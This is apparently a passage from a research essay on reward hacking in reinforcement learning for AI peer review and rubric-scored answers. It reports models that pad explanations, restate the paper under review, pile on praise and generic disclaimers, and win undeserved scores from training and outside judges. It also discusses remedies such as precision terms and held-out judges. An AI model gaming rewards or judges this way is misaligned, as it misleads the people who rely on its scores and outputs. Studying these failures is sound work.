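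In the original experiment, the decision-only, recall-only and judge-model results each come from a single run, as do the results for two of the three noise levels. No model had more than about four billion parameters. The task is far narrower than reviewing a paper. The reward depends on which features an explanation mentions, so a clear explanation and a clumsy one can score the same.

Even an F1 score can fail to detect padding. On five real sets of access rules, a model trained for sufficiency had the highest F1, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact reward. It cited nearly every feature, which gave it a recall of 0.965 but one of the lowest precisions, 0.702. The differences in F1 were within the margin of error, so the padding was apparent from the recall and precision but not from F1.

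### Reviews that repeat the paper

Peer review has no exact reward, but rewards for review quality have caused similar problems. In *REMOR* (May 2025), Taechoyotin and Acuna tried to train a reviewer that would be less shallow and less flattering than earlier systems. Their reward had nine parts. Eight measured how much of the review consisted of particular kinds of sentence, such as criticism, praise, examples or suggestions. The ninth, METEOR, measured how much wording the review shared with the paper under review.

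REMOR-U gave equal weight to each part of its reward. REMOR-H used weights estimated from a small set of human choices between pairs of reviews. Out of a total weight of 9, REMOR-H gave 8.67 to METEOR and 0.01 to criticism. People may have preferred reviews that engaged closely with the paper, but a model can also raise its METEOR score by restating the paper at length.

| | Human reviews | After fine-tuning | REMOR-U | REMOR-H |
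|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared wording (METEOR) | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.063 |
| Criticism | 0.212 | 0.231 | 0.310 | 0.169 |
| Praise | 0.129 | 0.263 | 0.605 | 0.333 |
| Reward with human-derived weights | 0.285 | 0.276 | 0.470 | 0.670 |

REMOR-H earned by far the highest reward under the human-derived weights, but Taechoyotin and Acuna found its reviews "too long and redundant" and hard to understand as a whole. Shared wording had nearly tripled since fine-tuning, while criticism had fallen by about a quarter. A shuffling test would not detect this fault.

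The researchers considered REMOR-U's reviews better, though no independent reviewers checked this. REMOR-U may also have learned a shortcut. Its score for praise was more than four times that of human reviews, even though excessive praise was one of the faults the researchers set out to correct. The eight content scores add up to about 3.8 for REMOR-U and 1.6 for human reviewers, which suggests that its typical sentence counted towards several categories. For example, a remark that the results are interesting but need clearer presentation could earn credit for praise, criticism, results and presentation, even though it would fit thousands of papers.

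The same researchers' later system, *REM-CTX*, adds rewards for agreeing with prepared notes on the paper's figures and novelty. When every part of the reward had equal weight, criticism was the only measure of review quality that fell during training. It tended to move opposite to most of the others, including praise and agreement with the novelty notes. An equally weighted sum allows this because gains in other parts can offset a loss in criticism. The published curves are standardized, so they show the direction of the change but not its size.

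The new rewards could also encourage reviewers to say less. Each reward is the fraction of sentences on a topic that agree with the notes. One safe remark about the figures scores 1, while nine correct observations and one that conflicts with the notes score 0.9.

### Rubrics that reward inclusion

Rubrics break quality into separate criteria, but a model can exploit both the judge that applies the criteria and what the criteria leave out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge model considered met. Three stronger models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics.

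With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, a growing share of the model's apparent progress was false. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. The share that all three outside judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, gpt-oss-120b, that share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise.

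In about a fifth of the wrongly credited cases, the answer was on the right topic but did not make the required claim. A generic remark can therefore earn the credit meant for a specific one. Other common mistakes were accepting half of a two-part requirement and crediting a point that the answer only implied.

Using a better judge in training did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. After a model was trained on medical questions with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the three outside judges preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The next table shows their average ratings without the rubrics.

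| Quality, rated from 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 8.6% rewarded the absence of errors or unwanted content. The share of criteria met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, compared with a rise from 21.1% to 33.7% for specific factual statements. Advice to consult a doctor suits almost any medical question, so the model improved most on the criteria it could meet with reusable text.

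The size of the preference for the untrained model is less certain. Judges working without a rubric were told that a short, accurate answer should beat a long list with several errors, which favors the untrained model's shorter answers. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Each result comes from one training run, and language models made all the comparisons, although they had agreed fairly well with human experts on separate data.

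*ActReview* warns that a general rubric for peer review may reward stock advice such as "additional experiments". It therefore uses a separate rubric for each weakness of each reviewed paper. These rubrics are based partly on the model's own flawed outputs, which show what the criteria need to rule out.

### Making irrelevant material costly

*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a precision term to the same kind of rubric reward. Its method, FORK, splits an answer into units of about one sentence. Each rubric criterion carries one point of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it. A sentence with too little credit counts as unnecessary, so repeating a point doesn't help. Precision is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, and the reward combines it with rubric coverage in a weighted harmonic mean.

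Suppose two answers cover every criterion, one in five sentences that are all correct and necessary, the other in 20 sentences of which only five are. Both earn 1 for coverage. With equal weights on coverage and precision, FORK gives the first answer 1 and the second 0.40.

GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's on only 10.6% of medical questions when training used the usual coverage reward, and on 68.0% when it used FORK. On HealthBench, the share rose from 22.1% to 74.1%. The FORK answers covered the rubrics about as well and were 2.6 times shorter. GPT-5.4 was not the training judge, but it used the same instructions as in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. Ryu and colleagues report that the FORK model also beat the untrained one under other instructions.

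The method depends on a rubric that lists everything worth saying. If the rubric for the wheat paper came from reviewers who all missed the neighbouring fields, a sentence about those fields would count as unnecessary, and the model would learn to leave out its best criticism.

A simpler remedy is to penalize the number of items. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) trains a model to name emotions. Its reward ignored synonyms, so naming more emotions raised the chance of a match without any penalty. One of the penalties it introduces divides the number of reference words by the number the model gives, so giving six words when the reference has three would halve the reward. In the security-filter experiment, a penalty on the number of cited features would have targeted the padding, which a word limit could not do.

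Detail and relevance remain hard to balance. When Chen and colleagues gave more weight to the number of facts in their reward for precision and relevance, their model's win rate against the original fell from 54.4% to 45.7%.

### Judges kept out of training

The training reward often doesn't reveal these problems. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with small judges eventually received very high rewards from them. But quality, as scored by a larger judge not used in training, fell sharply when the training judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, and fell less when it reasoned.

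An outside judge needs different criteria as well as different model weights. Mahmoud and colleagues' three outside judges missed the decline in overall quality as long as they used the training rubrics. The same concern applies to ReviewRL's two judges.

A model can also learn to write text that scores well with judges that weren't used to train it. *Checking the Checkers* describes models that were trained with reasoning judges and also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger reference judge. Their outputs won 89.6% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2. For reviews of papers, people can check whether each criticism is correct, and a shuffling test can then show whether the correct criticisms would fit other papers.
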